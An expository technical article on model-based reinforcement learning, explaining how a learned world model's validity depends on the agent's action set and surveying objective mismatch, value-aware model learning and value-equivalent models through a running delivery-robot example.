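# World-Model Validity When an Agent Gains New Actions

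## Agents, world models and action sets

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts the results of the agent's actions, including any rewards. Robots, game-playing programs and other artificial agents often learn such a model from experience, then plan by comparing the predicted results of different courses of action and choosing the best. A model is valid if it is accurate enough for the decisions the agent faces, even if it doesn't describe the world completely.

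An agent's world model can stop being valid when the agent acquires a skill, a tool or a new way of moving, even if neither the model nor the world has changed. The effects of the new action may depend on a distinction that the model omits because it made no difference to the effects of the old actions. A revised model may no longer contain the terms in which designers stated the agent's goals, which researchers call an ontological crisis. Most of the formal vocabulary for these problems comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards.

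### The decision problem

The standard description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of five items:

$$\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states the agent and its surroundings can be in, and the action set $A$ contains the actions the agent can choose from. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s, a, s')$ is a number the agent receives for that step, and $r(s,a)$ is its average over the possible next states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

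The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows that policy from then on:

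$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

Nobody has to add up that endless sum directly. The Bellman update takes any guess $v$ at the values and improves it by looking one step ahead, adding the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid s)\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \,\right]$$

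With repetition, the update converges to $v_\pi$ from any starting guess. To find the best policy, the agent replaces the average over actions with a maximum and, in each state, picks the action in $A$ that maximizes the bracketed expression. The formulas stay the same when the action set grows, but the maximum is then taken over more actions, and the agent needs $r$ and $p$ for each of them.

Real agents seldom see the whole state. In the survey's example, a camera image of a door might come from many different places, each requiring a different action. Such agents therefore keep an internal state, update it with every observation, and use it to plan. The formulas above assume a visible state only for brevity.

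A delivery robot's task is a simple example of an MDP. Some of the robot's crates are empty and some hold glass. At first the robot can only push a crate to its destination, so $A = \{\text{push}\}$, and each delivery gives a reward of 10 whatever is inside. Later the robot also learns to toss crates, so its action set becomes $A^+ = \{\text{push}, \text{toss}\}$. Tossing an empty crate gives a reward of 12, but tossing a crate of glass breaks the glass and gives a reward of −20.

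| Action | Empty crate | Crate of glass |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 10 | 10 |
| Toss | 12 | −20 |

Each delivery ends an episode, so the value of an action is simply its reward and the discount plays no part.

### Planning with a learned model

The agent usually starts without knowing $p$ and $r$. In model-based reinforcement learning, it learns approximations of both and uses them in the Bellman update instead. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another survey, divides the work into two steps, learning the dynamics and combining planning with learning. In practice the steps alternate. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop, in which the agent acts and stores what happened, fits the model to the stored transitions, uses the model to improve the policy, and acts again. The agent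 usually fits the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidate model that gives the highest probability to the next states it observed.

An agent can use the finished model in two ways. In decision-time planning, it searches forward from its present state, takes the first action of the best sequence it finds, observes the result and searches again. In background planning, it generates imaginary experience from the model, trains a policy on that experience, and then acts without searching. Background planning gives faster reactions. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, decision-time planning lets an agent train its model on data without rewards and then optimise any reward function supplied later.

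Background planning and decision-time planning also respond differently to a new action. A policy from background planning does not include tossing and needs further training before the robot will toss anything. A decision-time planner can consider tossing at once, provided that its model accepts the new action as an input, and it will act on whatever the model predicts. Adding actions also increases its computing time. An exhaustive search to depth $d$ takes on the order of $(|S| \times |A|)^d$ steps, so doubling the action set makes a three-step search eight times as long.

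A world model's predictions are only as good as the data it was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that planning may query the model at states where the agent has collected no data. Predictions there can be unreliable, and the policy may learn the wrong thing. This is the reason for alternating between acting and learning, since each improved policy collects data from the states it leads to.

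### Three kinds of capability gain

A capability gain is any change that expands what the agent can do. It can be a new basic action, a new skill built from old actions, or a new tool, and the model has to meet different requirements for each.

**A new basic action**, such as tossing, is the simplest case. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) extends the standard MDP, which has a fixed set of actions, to a "lifelong" MDP in which new actions arrive between episodes. Each new batch is added to the existing actions by set union, and everything else (states, transition probabilities, rewards, discount) stays the same. The paper's examples include new medicines in a system that advises on prescriptions and new products in a recommender system.

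What can experience with old actions teach about new ones? In the most general case Chandak and colleagues see very little hope, since a new action could be entirely unlike its predecessors. They therefore assume that all actions, present and future, are points in an underlying space that the agent cannot see, and that nearby points have similar effects. If $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the points for two actions, then for some constant $\rho$ and every state $s$

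$$\lVert P(\cdot \mid s, e_i) - P(\cdot \mid s, e_j) \rVert_1 \le \rho \, \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert_1 .$$

This is a substantive assumption about the world, and the agent's old data does not guarantee that it holds for the next action the agent gains.

If known actions are only sometimes available, as when a robot's arm is busy, the designer can include the list of currently available actions in the state, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. Chandak and colleagues point out that this fails in their setting, because the list would have to include actions the agent has never encountered, and the state space would change between episodes.

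**A new skill** consists of old actions in a new arrangement. The usual formal version is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020) defines an option as a triple $(I, \pi, \beta)$, where $I$ is the set of states in which the agent may start the option, $\pi$ is the policy it follows while the option runs, and $\beta$ gives the probability of stopping in each state. A planner that chooses among options needs predictions of the form $p(s', d \mid s, o)$, the probability that option $o$, started in $s$, ends in $s'$ after $d$ steps. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on robots, cautions that a skill's termination does not establish that it had its intended effect. For example, an option for opening a door may stop while the door is still shut.

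Chandak and colleagues describe new options as "in essence new actions". This is fair for a planner that chooses from a list of options and motor commands, but the difference between the two matters for the world model. A one-step model that is correct for every state and every action in $A$ already implies the correct prediction for any sequence of those actions, so it needs no further training when the agent gains a new skill. Few learned models are that good. Most are accurate around the states that the agent's earlier behaviour visited, and a new skill brings new policies, which can lead to states the agent has never been in. Suppose the delivery robot works out how to get a crate up a ramp by a long series of ordinary pushes. Its action set hasn't changed, but it is now on a loading dock about which it has no data.

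Options also fit poorly with the definition of a policy given above. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the choice of a basic action while an option runs depends on the option as well as on the state. A robot in a corridor may turn left if it is fetching a crate and right if it is returning from a delivery. This behaviour is called "semi-Markov", and a designer can make it depend on the state alone by including the current option in the state.

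A new tool or effector, such as a gripper or a second arm, tends to add several actions at once. It can also add to what the model must describe, such as whether the gripper is holding anything, and change the effects of old actions. For example, a robot with a heavy arm on one side may no longer push in a straight line. The lifelong MDP does not quite fit this case because its formal definition holds everything except the action set constant, although Chandak and colleagues mention added robot components as an example.

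*Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies how to train a policy on one set of discrete actions so that it can solve tasks with actions it has never seen. The policy must do this without retraining, which would require too many interactions with the environment. The paper opens with the example of a cook making a salad with unfamiliar tools, and it treats unseen tools, new products and newly acquired skills as instances of the same problem. This grouping is reasonable for studying how a policy should choose from an unfamiliar list of actions, but less so for studying which parts of a world model still hold.

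Borderline cases between new skills and new basic actions are common. When a robot that can already grasp and lift finds a crowbar, levering a crate open is a new skill, but the robot's basic actions are the same as before. If an engineer bolts the crowbar to a new motor on the robot, the robot has a new effector and new commands. The classification depends on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its surroundings.

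### Changes of reward and changes of environment

A change in the reward or the environment can also disrupt a planner, even when the agent's abilities stay the same. In a goal-conditioned MDP, for example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state $g$ and 0 otherwise, so changing $g$ changes $r$ but not $p$. Contextual MDPs represent changes in the environment with a hidden parameter that affects both the dynamics and the rewards, as in a video game that generates a new level for every episode. For the delivery robot, the reward changes if a customer starts to pay 5 instead of 10 for glass, and the environment changes if a leak makes the floor slippery.

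| Change | Action set | Old actions in familiar states | What the model now has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New basic action | Grows | Same effects, same rewards | Effects and rewards of the new action |
| New skill from old actions | Same | Same effects, same rewards | Old actions in unfamiliar states |
| New tool or effector | Usually grows | Effects may differ with the tool in place | New actions, often with new features of the state |
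| New reward | Same | Same effects, different rewards | The new rewards |
| Changed environment | Same | Different effects, perhaps different rewards | The new dynamics |

In practice, the two cases differ in when an error can be detected. On a slippery floor, the robot's predictions about pushing begin to fail during ordinary work, and the next round of learning can correct them. After the robot gains the ability to toss, its old data are still true and its predictions about pushing still succeed, and no mistake about tossing can show up until it tosses something.

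### Validity relative to an action set

"Accurate enough for the decisions the agent faces" can be made exact in several ways. A direct one is to measure what the agent loses by trusting the model. Let $v^*_A$ be the value of the best policy with actions from $A$ in the true environment, and let $\tilde{\pi}_A$ be the policy that the agent arrives at when it plans over $A$ with its model. The model is then valid for $A$, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

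$$v^*_A(s) - v_{\tilde{\pi}_A}(s) \le \varepsilon$$

for every state $s$ in which the agent may have to decide. The action set enters both terms, so a verdict reached for $A$ does not carry over to $A^+$. A robot whose model records only "crate", with no mention of contents, is a case in point: the model is perfectly valid for pushing, and any losses begin with tossing.

Grimm and colleagues argue more generally that there is no reason to distinguish between two models that give the same results for the policies and value functions they will be used with. They call such models value equivalent, meaning that the models produce the same Bellman updates for all of those policies and value functions. A policy over $\{\text{push}\}$ never tosses a crate, so two models can disagree completely about tossing and still be interchangeable for a robot that can only push.

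A standard error bound makes the same dependence visible from the side of the data. Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ really earns on average, and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ for the return that the learned model predicts. Wei and colleagues quote a result of Xu and others from 2020, for a known reward function:

$$\left| J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi) \right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left( \sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi} \right)$$

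Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The term $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ bounds the model's average error over the states and actions in the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in any state, of $\pi$ from the policy that collected the data. This divergence is infinite whenever $\pi$ gives some probability to an action that the data-collecting policy never took.

A robot that has only ever pushed is in this position when it considers a toss. Even if its model fits the data perfectly, with $\epsilon_{\hat M} = 0$, the right-hand side is infinite. This means that accuracy on pushes guarantees nothing about tosses, though the model may still be right about them. The bound can stay finite for a new skill if the robot used to take the skill's actions at least occasionally in the same states, but it may still be too loose to help. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$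 is 10,000, so even a small departure from the old policy permits a very large error in the predicted return.

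## Why accurate models can plan badly

A more accurate model can produce a worse plan, even when the agent's action set stays the same. Most model-based agents are designed to plan better by making the model more accurate on the data, an approach suggested by the error bound of Xu and others. But the actual error can be far below an upper bound, so lowering the bound does not necessarily reduce the error.

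Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. They describe model-based reinforcement learning as two separate optimizations. Training fits the model parameters $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, and control picks the actions with the highest predicted reward over the next $T$ steps:

$$\text{Training: } \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad \text{Control: } \arg\max_{a_{t:t+T}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)\right]$$

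Objective mismatch is the gap between training a model to predict accurately and using it to choose actions that earn high reward. The training loss does not include reward, so it penalizes a prediction error that ruins the task no more than an equally large error that has no effect on the task.

Lambert and colleagues trace the practice to system identification, a branch of control engineering in which engineers collect enough data to cover all states and actions, fit one global model and use it for any task. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, tries to learn from little data and gathers most of it while pursuing a single goal.

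### Likelihood and reward in experiments

Lambert and colleagues tested how closely accuracy and performance go together, using 1,000 trained models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They measured each model's likelihood on three kinds of data (expert runs, runs by the learning agent, and points spread over the whole state space) and compared it with the average reward over ten trials. On expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, with considerable scatter. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear relationship on the points spread over all of it.

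This is partly expected, because data from the whole state space tests a model on situations that a competent controller never reaches. That explanation fits a second experiment less well, because it measured likelihood on data from the agent's own runs. Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood fell. The reward dropped to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Plans from the two models looked much the same except around one time step.

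This was a deliberate attack on one model, so it proves that a model with high likelihood can still lead to bad planning, but not how often this happens. Ordinary training can cause a milder form of the problem. In another cartpole test, with 50 models of each type, the probabilistic models reached high rewards and then got worse at control, while their error on held-out data was still slowly falling after 500 passes through the training set. Stopping training at the lowest prediction error would therefore have missed the best controller.

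As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues proposed giving each training example a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the best trajectory. This improved cartpole performance with small training sets, but results became more variable with larger ones. Training only on points very close to the best trajectory also hurt performance, because the controller sometimes strayed into nearby states that the model hadn't been trained on. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge a practical drawback, which is that the designer has to know the best trajectory before training the model that will be used to find it.

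### Four ways to change the training signal

Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers on objective mismatch into four families.

**Distribution correction** keeps the likelihood but weights each recorded transition by its relevance, as Lambert and colleagues did. The weight may depend on the return of the trajectory, on how closely the policy that collected the data resembles the current one, or on how strongly the transition affects the next policy improvement. Wang and others (2023) gave a good reason to weight by policy similarity. They found that a model trained equally on all its data made larger errors on the most recent data, which matters most to the current policy. Weights can only shift emphasis among recorded transitions, so they can't supply information about an action the agent has never taken.

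**Control as inference** turns planning into a statistical problem, in which one assumes that the agent will succeed and infers the trajectories that would lead there. The model and the policy can then share one objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derived such an objective for problems with positive rewards. If $p$ is the true dynamics and $q$ the learned model, then for any $q$ and any policy $\pi$

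$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \,\tilde r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = (1-\gamma)\log\frac{r(s,a)}{1-\gamma} + \log p(s' \mid s,a) - \log q(s' \mid s,a)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the real return. The right side is the policy's return inside the model, with a penalty for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. Changing either the model or the policy to raise the right side therefore raises a guaranteed minimum on the real return.

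In a random environment, the model that maximizes this bound differs from the true one by giving extra probability to trajectories with high returns. In a grid world where noise pushes the agent in random directions, Eysenbach and colleagues' learned model predicted that the noise would push the agent towards the goal, and the agent solved the task faster than a standard learner with a perfect model. In another grid world, they forced the model to make identical predictions across blocks of nine squares, which made it too coarse to show the obstacles. The penalty kept the agent away from places where the model was wrong. Without it, the agent tried to walk through a wall.

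The guarantee is weaker in practice. Because $p$ is unknown, a classifier that distinguishes real transitions from simulated ones has to estimate the penalty, and the bound holds only if the classifier is optimal. On the robotic tasks the penalty also discouraged exploration, so Eysenbach and colleagues dropped it from the policy's reward, and the theorem no longer covers the resulting method. That method did about as well as a leading likelihood-based method on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks.

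**Value equivalence** trains the model to get values right. **Differentiable planning** is more direct because it treats the planner as part of the network, so the error in the final decision or value estimate can flow back through the planning steps and change the model. For example, Nikishin and others chose a model whose planned values best satisfied the Bellman equation on real transitions. This approach needs no separate measure of prediction accuracy, but it requires solving a nested optimization problem, since every change to the model also changes the resulting plan.

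### Value-aware model learning

The largest of the four families is value equivalence, and its first method was value-aware model learning, or VAML. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called the usual likelihood loss "an overkill" because it ignores the structure of the decision problem. In a Bellman update with known rewards, the model matters only through the expected value of the next state. VAML therefore measures the error in that expectation:

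$$L(\hat p) = \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, \sup_{v \in F} \left|\, \sum_{s'} \left[\,p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\right] v(s') \right|^2$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution of states and actions in the data, and $F$ is the set of value functions the planner might use. The designer doesn't know the right value function in advance, so the loss takes the worst case in $F$.

A model with a high enough likelihood also does well on this measure. For each state and action, the error inside the bars is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the largest absolute value of any $v$ in $F$, where $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth. But the bound can be very loose. Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018) gives the extreme case in which every value function in $F$ is constant. Every model then has a VAML loss of zero, however wrong its predictions,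 and any data used to improve a model's likelihood is wasted.

The worst case over $F$ is easy to handle for linear value functions, but *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it is hard to find for neural networks. Farahmand's iterative version avoids this search. Each round of Bellman updates uses the model only to compute the next state's expected value under the current value estimate $v_k$. The agent can therefore fit the model to $v_k$, update the values, and refit the model to $v_{k+1}$.

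### Whether value-aware losses recover correct models

In practice the agent can't compute the expectations in these losses exactly and has to estimate them from samples. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that this can lead to the wrong model. Their analysis also covers the loss behind MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. Suppose the agent draws one next state $\hat s$ from its model, observes one real next state $s'$, and squares the difference in value. On average this gives

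$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v(\hat s) - v(s'))^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[v]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(v) + \mathrm{Var}_{p}(v).$$

The first term is the intended loss, and the last term doesn't depend on the model. The middle term causes the problem, because the agent can reduce it by making the model overconfident.

This can lead the delivery robot to a bad decision. Suppose it can already toss crates but can't tell what is in them, and three-quarters are empty. Suppose also that each payment counts as the value of the state that follows. A toss is then worth $0.75 \times 12 - 0.25 \times 20 = 4$ on average, while a push earns 10, so the robot should push. The first two terms of the loss come to 192 for the correct model but only 64 for a model in which every toss succeeds. That second model predicts 12 from every toss, so a robot using it tosses every crate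 and earns, on average, 6 less per crate than it would by pushing.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the model loss by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss. MuZero's loss has a further problem because it also trains the value function. When the model is stochastic, the loss pulls together the values of different possible next states, even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values separately.

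A deterministic model has no variance, so it avoids the bias. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity assumptions, some deterministic model gives exactly the right expected value one step ahead, even in a random environment. Intuitively, if values vary continuously over a connected set of states, some state has a value equal to the average. For the robot, that state would be an imaginary crate worth 4, neither intact nor broken. Predicting this crate is good enough for choosing between pushing and tossing, but it doesn't help the robot decide whether to fetch a broom.

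In tests on 1,000 small random decision problems, the corrected loss gave the lowest value errors except where the environment was nearly deterministic. On seven harder tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, it clearly improved the MuZero-style method for humanoids but made less difference for dogs. The iterative VAML loss achieved little on the humanoid tasks until the researchers added a second loss for predicting features of the next state. The corrected losses can therefore recover models that give correct values but are not necessarily correct models of the world, and a value signal alone may be too little to learn from.

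### The case for decision-focused models

Any model has limited capacity, and the world contains far more predictable detail than a decision requires. Suppose the delivery robot can push and toss, half its crates are empty, and its model can store only one fact about each crate: whether it is empty, or which of eight equally common patterns is on its label. Storing the pattern saves three bits in predicting the next camera image, while storing the contents saves at most one, so likelihood training favours the pattern. But a robot whose model stores the contents can toss the empty crates and push the rest, earning an average of 11 per delivery, while one whose model stores only the patterns does best by pushing everything and earns 10.

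Better sensors make this problem worse, since they add detail faster than they add relevant facts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same objection to models trained to reconstruct images that are full of detail unrelated to reward. More data doesn't solve it either if the true dynamics lie outside the set of models that the agent can represent. Farahmand's error bound puts the point mathematically. For a fixed value function $v$, with high probability,

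$$\left\lVert (\hat p - p)\,v \right\rVert^2 \le \inf_{p' \in M} \left\lVert (p' - p)\,v \right\rVert^2 + \frac{C}{n^{1/(1+\alpha)}}$$

where $(\hat p - p)v$ is the error in the next state's expected value, $M$ is the set of available models, $n$ is the number of samples, $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) grows with the complexity of $M$, and $C$ collects the other constants. The first term on the right can be zero even if $M$ contains nothing resembling the true dynamics. All that it requires is one model in $M$ that gives the right expected values.

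Experiments support the argument mainly when the model's capacity is limited. According to Wei and colleagues, VAML beat likelihood training in a small decision problem with a deliberately coarse model. The value-gradient method of 2022 reached about the same solutions as likelihood training when its networks were large, and did better when they had fewer layers or when the state included irrelevant variables. Nikishin and others found a similar advantage for differentiable planning. A related method that targets policy gradients, however, only matched likelihood training on simulated robots, though it handled irrelevant variables well in a simple linear problem. VAML performed poorly in Eysenbach and colleagues' comparison on one manipulation task.

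The case is strong for a fixed task and a small model, but it assumes that the designer or the agent knows, when training the model, which decisions the model will have to support. Lambert and colleagues' weights depend on the best trajectory for one task, and Eysenbach and colleagues' optimism depends on one reward function. Farahmand's iterative method doesn't need the final values in advance, but each $v_k$ is a maximum over the actions in $A$, so a new action can change the quantity the model is supposed to predict.

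The limited evidence on reusing such models comes mostly from new tasks rather than new actions. Eysenbach and colleagues found in a grid world that their optimistic model sped up learning on similar tasks and did not slow it on dissimilar ones. Training a model by likelihood doesn't guarantee that it can be reused either. When Lambert and colleagues moved the target position in cartpole, a model fitted by likelihood worked for nearby targets but did worse on distant ones, where it had little data.

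A new action creates a more basic problem for the capacity argument. While the robot can only push, there is no reason for a decision-focused model with room for one fact to store a crate's contents, but tossing will depend on them.

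## Value-equivalent models

A designer who wants a model to leave out irrelevant detail needs an exact test of what is irrelevant, and value equivalence provides one.

### The definition

A model $m = (r, p)$ consists of rewards and transition probabilities. Let $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ be the Bellman update for policy $\pi$ in the true environment, and let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same update computed with a learned model $\tilde m$. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions that assign a number to each state. Grimm and colleagues call $\tilde m$ value equivalent to the environment, with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$, if

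$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

The two sides must agree in every state. The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ need not be the true values of any policy, because a planner also applies the update to its early guesses, which are usually wrong.

Value-aware model learning, described above, measures how far a model is from this kind of agreement. Grimm and colleagues' 2020 paper is mainly about which models agree exactly and how many there are. Exact agreement is rare in practice, so *Deciding What to Model* (2022) uses an approximate version. It defines the distance between two models as the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates over all states, policies in $\Pi$ and functions in $\mathcal{V}$.

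### How policies and functions narrow the class

Each pair of a policy in $\Pi$ and a function in $\mathcal{V}$ adds an equation that a model must satisfy in every state. Adding to $\Pi$ or $\mathcal{V}$ can therefore remove models from the class but never add any. The true model satisfies all the equations, so it stays in the class if the agent can represent it. When $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal{V}$ every function, only the true model is left, or no model at all if the agent can't represent the true one.

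A model that gives the right Bellman update for each policy that always takes a single action also gives the right update for every other policy. This is because a Bellman update is an average over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For example, a model that gives the right update for always pushing and for always tossing also gives the right update for a robot that flips a coin between them, or that pushes in some states and tosses in others.

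Functions combine in a similar way. If the model's rewards are right, correct updates for two functions imply correct updates for any weighted sum of them, so including that sum adds no constraint on the model. With $|S|$ states, correct updates for $|S|$ linearly independent functions therefore imply correct updates for all other functions.

Grimm and colleagues use these facts to bound the size of the class. Suppose that the rewards are known, that $\Pi$ contains $m$ policies whose action probabilities are linearly independent in every state, and that $\mathcal{V}$ contains $k$ linearly independent functions. Let $\mathbb{P}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})$ be the set of transition probabilities that pass the test. Its dimension, which is the number of quantities still free to vary, satisfies

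$$\dim\left[\mathbb{P}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})\right] \le |S|\left(|S||A| - mk\right).$$

(The paper's formal definition requires the policies to be independent in only one state, but the proof needs independence in all of them.)

One of the paper's test environments, a grid world with 68 states and four actions, shows how the bound works. Without any test, a model of this environment has $67 \times 68 \times 4 = 18{,}224$ free quantities, because the last probability in each row follows from the other 67. With one policy per action, each new function lowers the bound by $4 \times 68 = 272$, and the bound reaches zero at 68 functions. With only three policies, it can't fall below $68 \times 68 = 4{,}624$, because at most 68 functions can be independent.

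Grimm and colleagues remark that when $m < |A|$, the test cannot determine the effects of all the actions, however large $\mathcal{V}$ is. For example, if the three policies each repeat one action, the test can fully determine the effects of those three actions but leaves the model's predictions for the fourth arbitrary. Adding functions to $\mathcal{V}$ gives more information only about the actions that the policies take.

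### Which functions a planner needs

A planner that starts from a given guess goes through only some functions, so $\mathcal{V}$ does not always have to contain every function. If it did, the principle would save nothing. Suppose that a set of functions is closed under Bellman updates, meaning that updating any function in the set, with any policy, gives another function in the set. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model needs to be right only for one policy per action and for enough functions to span this set. A planner that starts from any guess in the set then reaches the same solution as it would with the true model.

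Their example is an environment with three states. Entering state 1 always earns a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 both lead directly back to state 1. States 2 and 3 therefore have the same value, and their estimated values are equal after one update, whatever the initial guess. A model must give the right probability of staying in state 1, but it doesn't have to tell states 2 and 3 apart.

The agent's limits can also shorten the list. Many agents use a state abstraction, which groups states and gives every state in a group the same value. Such an agent can't tell apart two models that have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving between groups. More generally, if an agent computes values as a weighted sum of fixed features, the features can serve as $\mathcal{V}$. A model that passes for those features is as good as any other model for that agent.

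### Comparison with maximum likelihood

The same three states also show how likelihood training can lead to a bad decision. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, and it should choose whichever is more likely to keep it there. Its model is too simple to represent the true transition probabilities because it must always give states 1 and 3 equal probability. The table lists the probabilities of going from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

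| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Model fitted by likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Model fitted by value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The likelihood model gets the probability of state 2 right and splits the rest evenly, so $b$ looks better. The value-equivalent model is wrong about states 2 and 3, but it matches the probability of staying as closely as it can, which is enough for the agent to choose $a$. In the true environment, always choosing $a$ earns about 0.71 per step in the long run, while always choosing $b$ earns about 0.63.

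Grimm and colleagues then compared the two ways of fitting a model on three simulated tasks. In four rooms, the 68-state grid world, the agent looks for a rewarding corner. In catch, which has 250 states, it moves a paddle under a falling ball. The third task was cart-pole, which has continuous states, and there they used neural networks for both the model and the values. For each task they collected a million transitions by choosing actions at random, fitted models of limited capacity, planned with them, and tested the resulting policies in the task itself. In four rooms and catch they limited capacity by restricting the rank of the transition matrices, which in effect forces every prediction to pass through a small number of intermediate categories.

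For $\mathcal{V}$, Grimm and colleagues tried the true value functions of random policies, the agent's own state groupings and, in cart-pole, randomly generated neural networks. Over 30 runs per setting, the value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than the likelihood models, especially when model capacity was most limited. They did so even though the limited models were not guaranteed to include one that satisfied the definition of value equivalence exactly.

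But all these tests gave the model information about every action. The policy set contained one constant policy for each available action, and the random data also included every action. The results support the claim that a small model's capacity should be used to get values right, but they are not evidence about actions that the policy set leaves out.

### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition becomes harder to satisfy as the designer adds functions, until it demands a perfect model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid this by removing the choice of functions altogether. They compare the results of $k$ Bellman updates in a row instead of one. As $k$ grows, the starting function matters less and less, and in the limit only the values of the policies have to match:

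$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

Here $v_\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ in the environment and $\tilde v_\pi$ is its value in the model. A model in this class is a proper value-equivalent model. Checking whether the two values agree takes a single update in the model rather than an infinite number, because they agree exactly when that update leaves $v_\pi$ unchanged, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v_\pi = v_\pi$.

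A value-equivalent model can be very unlike the world. For example, suppose a shuttle runs between two stops, earning 3 on every trip out and nothing on every trip back. With $\gamma = 0.5$, being at the first stop is worth 4 and being at the second is worth 2. A model in which the shuttle never moves, but earns 2 per step at the first stop and 1 per step at the second, gives the same values, so it is value-equivalent. Grimm and colleagues use rings of states and motionless copies of this kind in their proofs.

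Adding policies to $\Pi$ excludes more models, but in general many remain even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. One reason is that states often have features that don't affect any value, such as the background of an image. A proper value-equivalent model can give these features any dynamics, whereas the 2020 definition, applied to all functions, requires the model to predict them correctly.

A model is good enough for planning if every policy has the same value in it as in the environment, because the best policy in the model is then also best in the environment. It is enough to match the values of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, because one of them is always optimal.

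The class of value-equivalent models for deterministic policies can be larger than the class for all policies. This helps when the agent's capacity is limited, because a larger class is more likely to include a model the agent can represent. Grimm and colleagues tested this in a 104-state version of four rooms by lowering the model's maximum rank in steps from 104 to 20. As capacity fell, models trained only on deterministic policies produced better plans than models trained on stochastic policies.

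In another experiment, the researchers trained 120 randomly initialized models towards each of six versions of the test, which ranged from a single update to the infinite limit. As the number of updates in the test grew, the trained models differed more from one another, and a wider range of models supported optimal planning. They also traced the paths of an optimal policy in one of the proper value-equivalent models. The agent often moved diagonally between squares, which is impossible in the real grid, but the values were still right.

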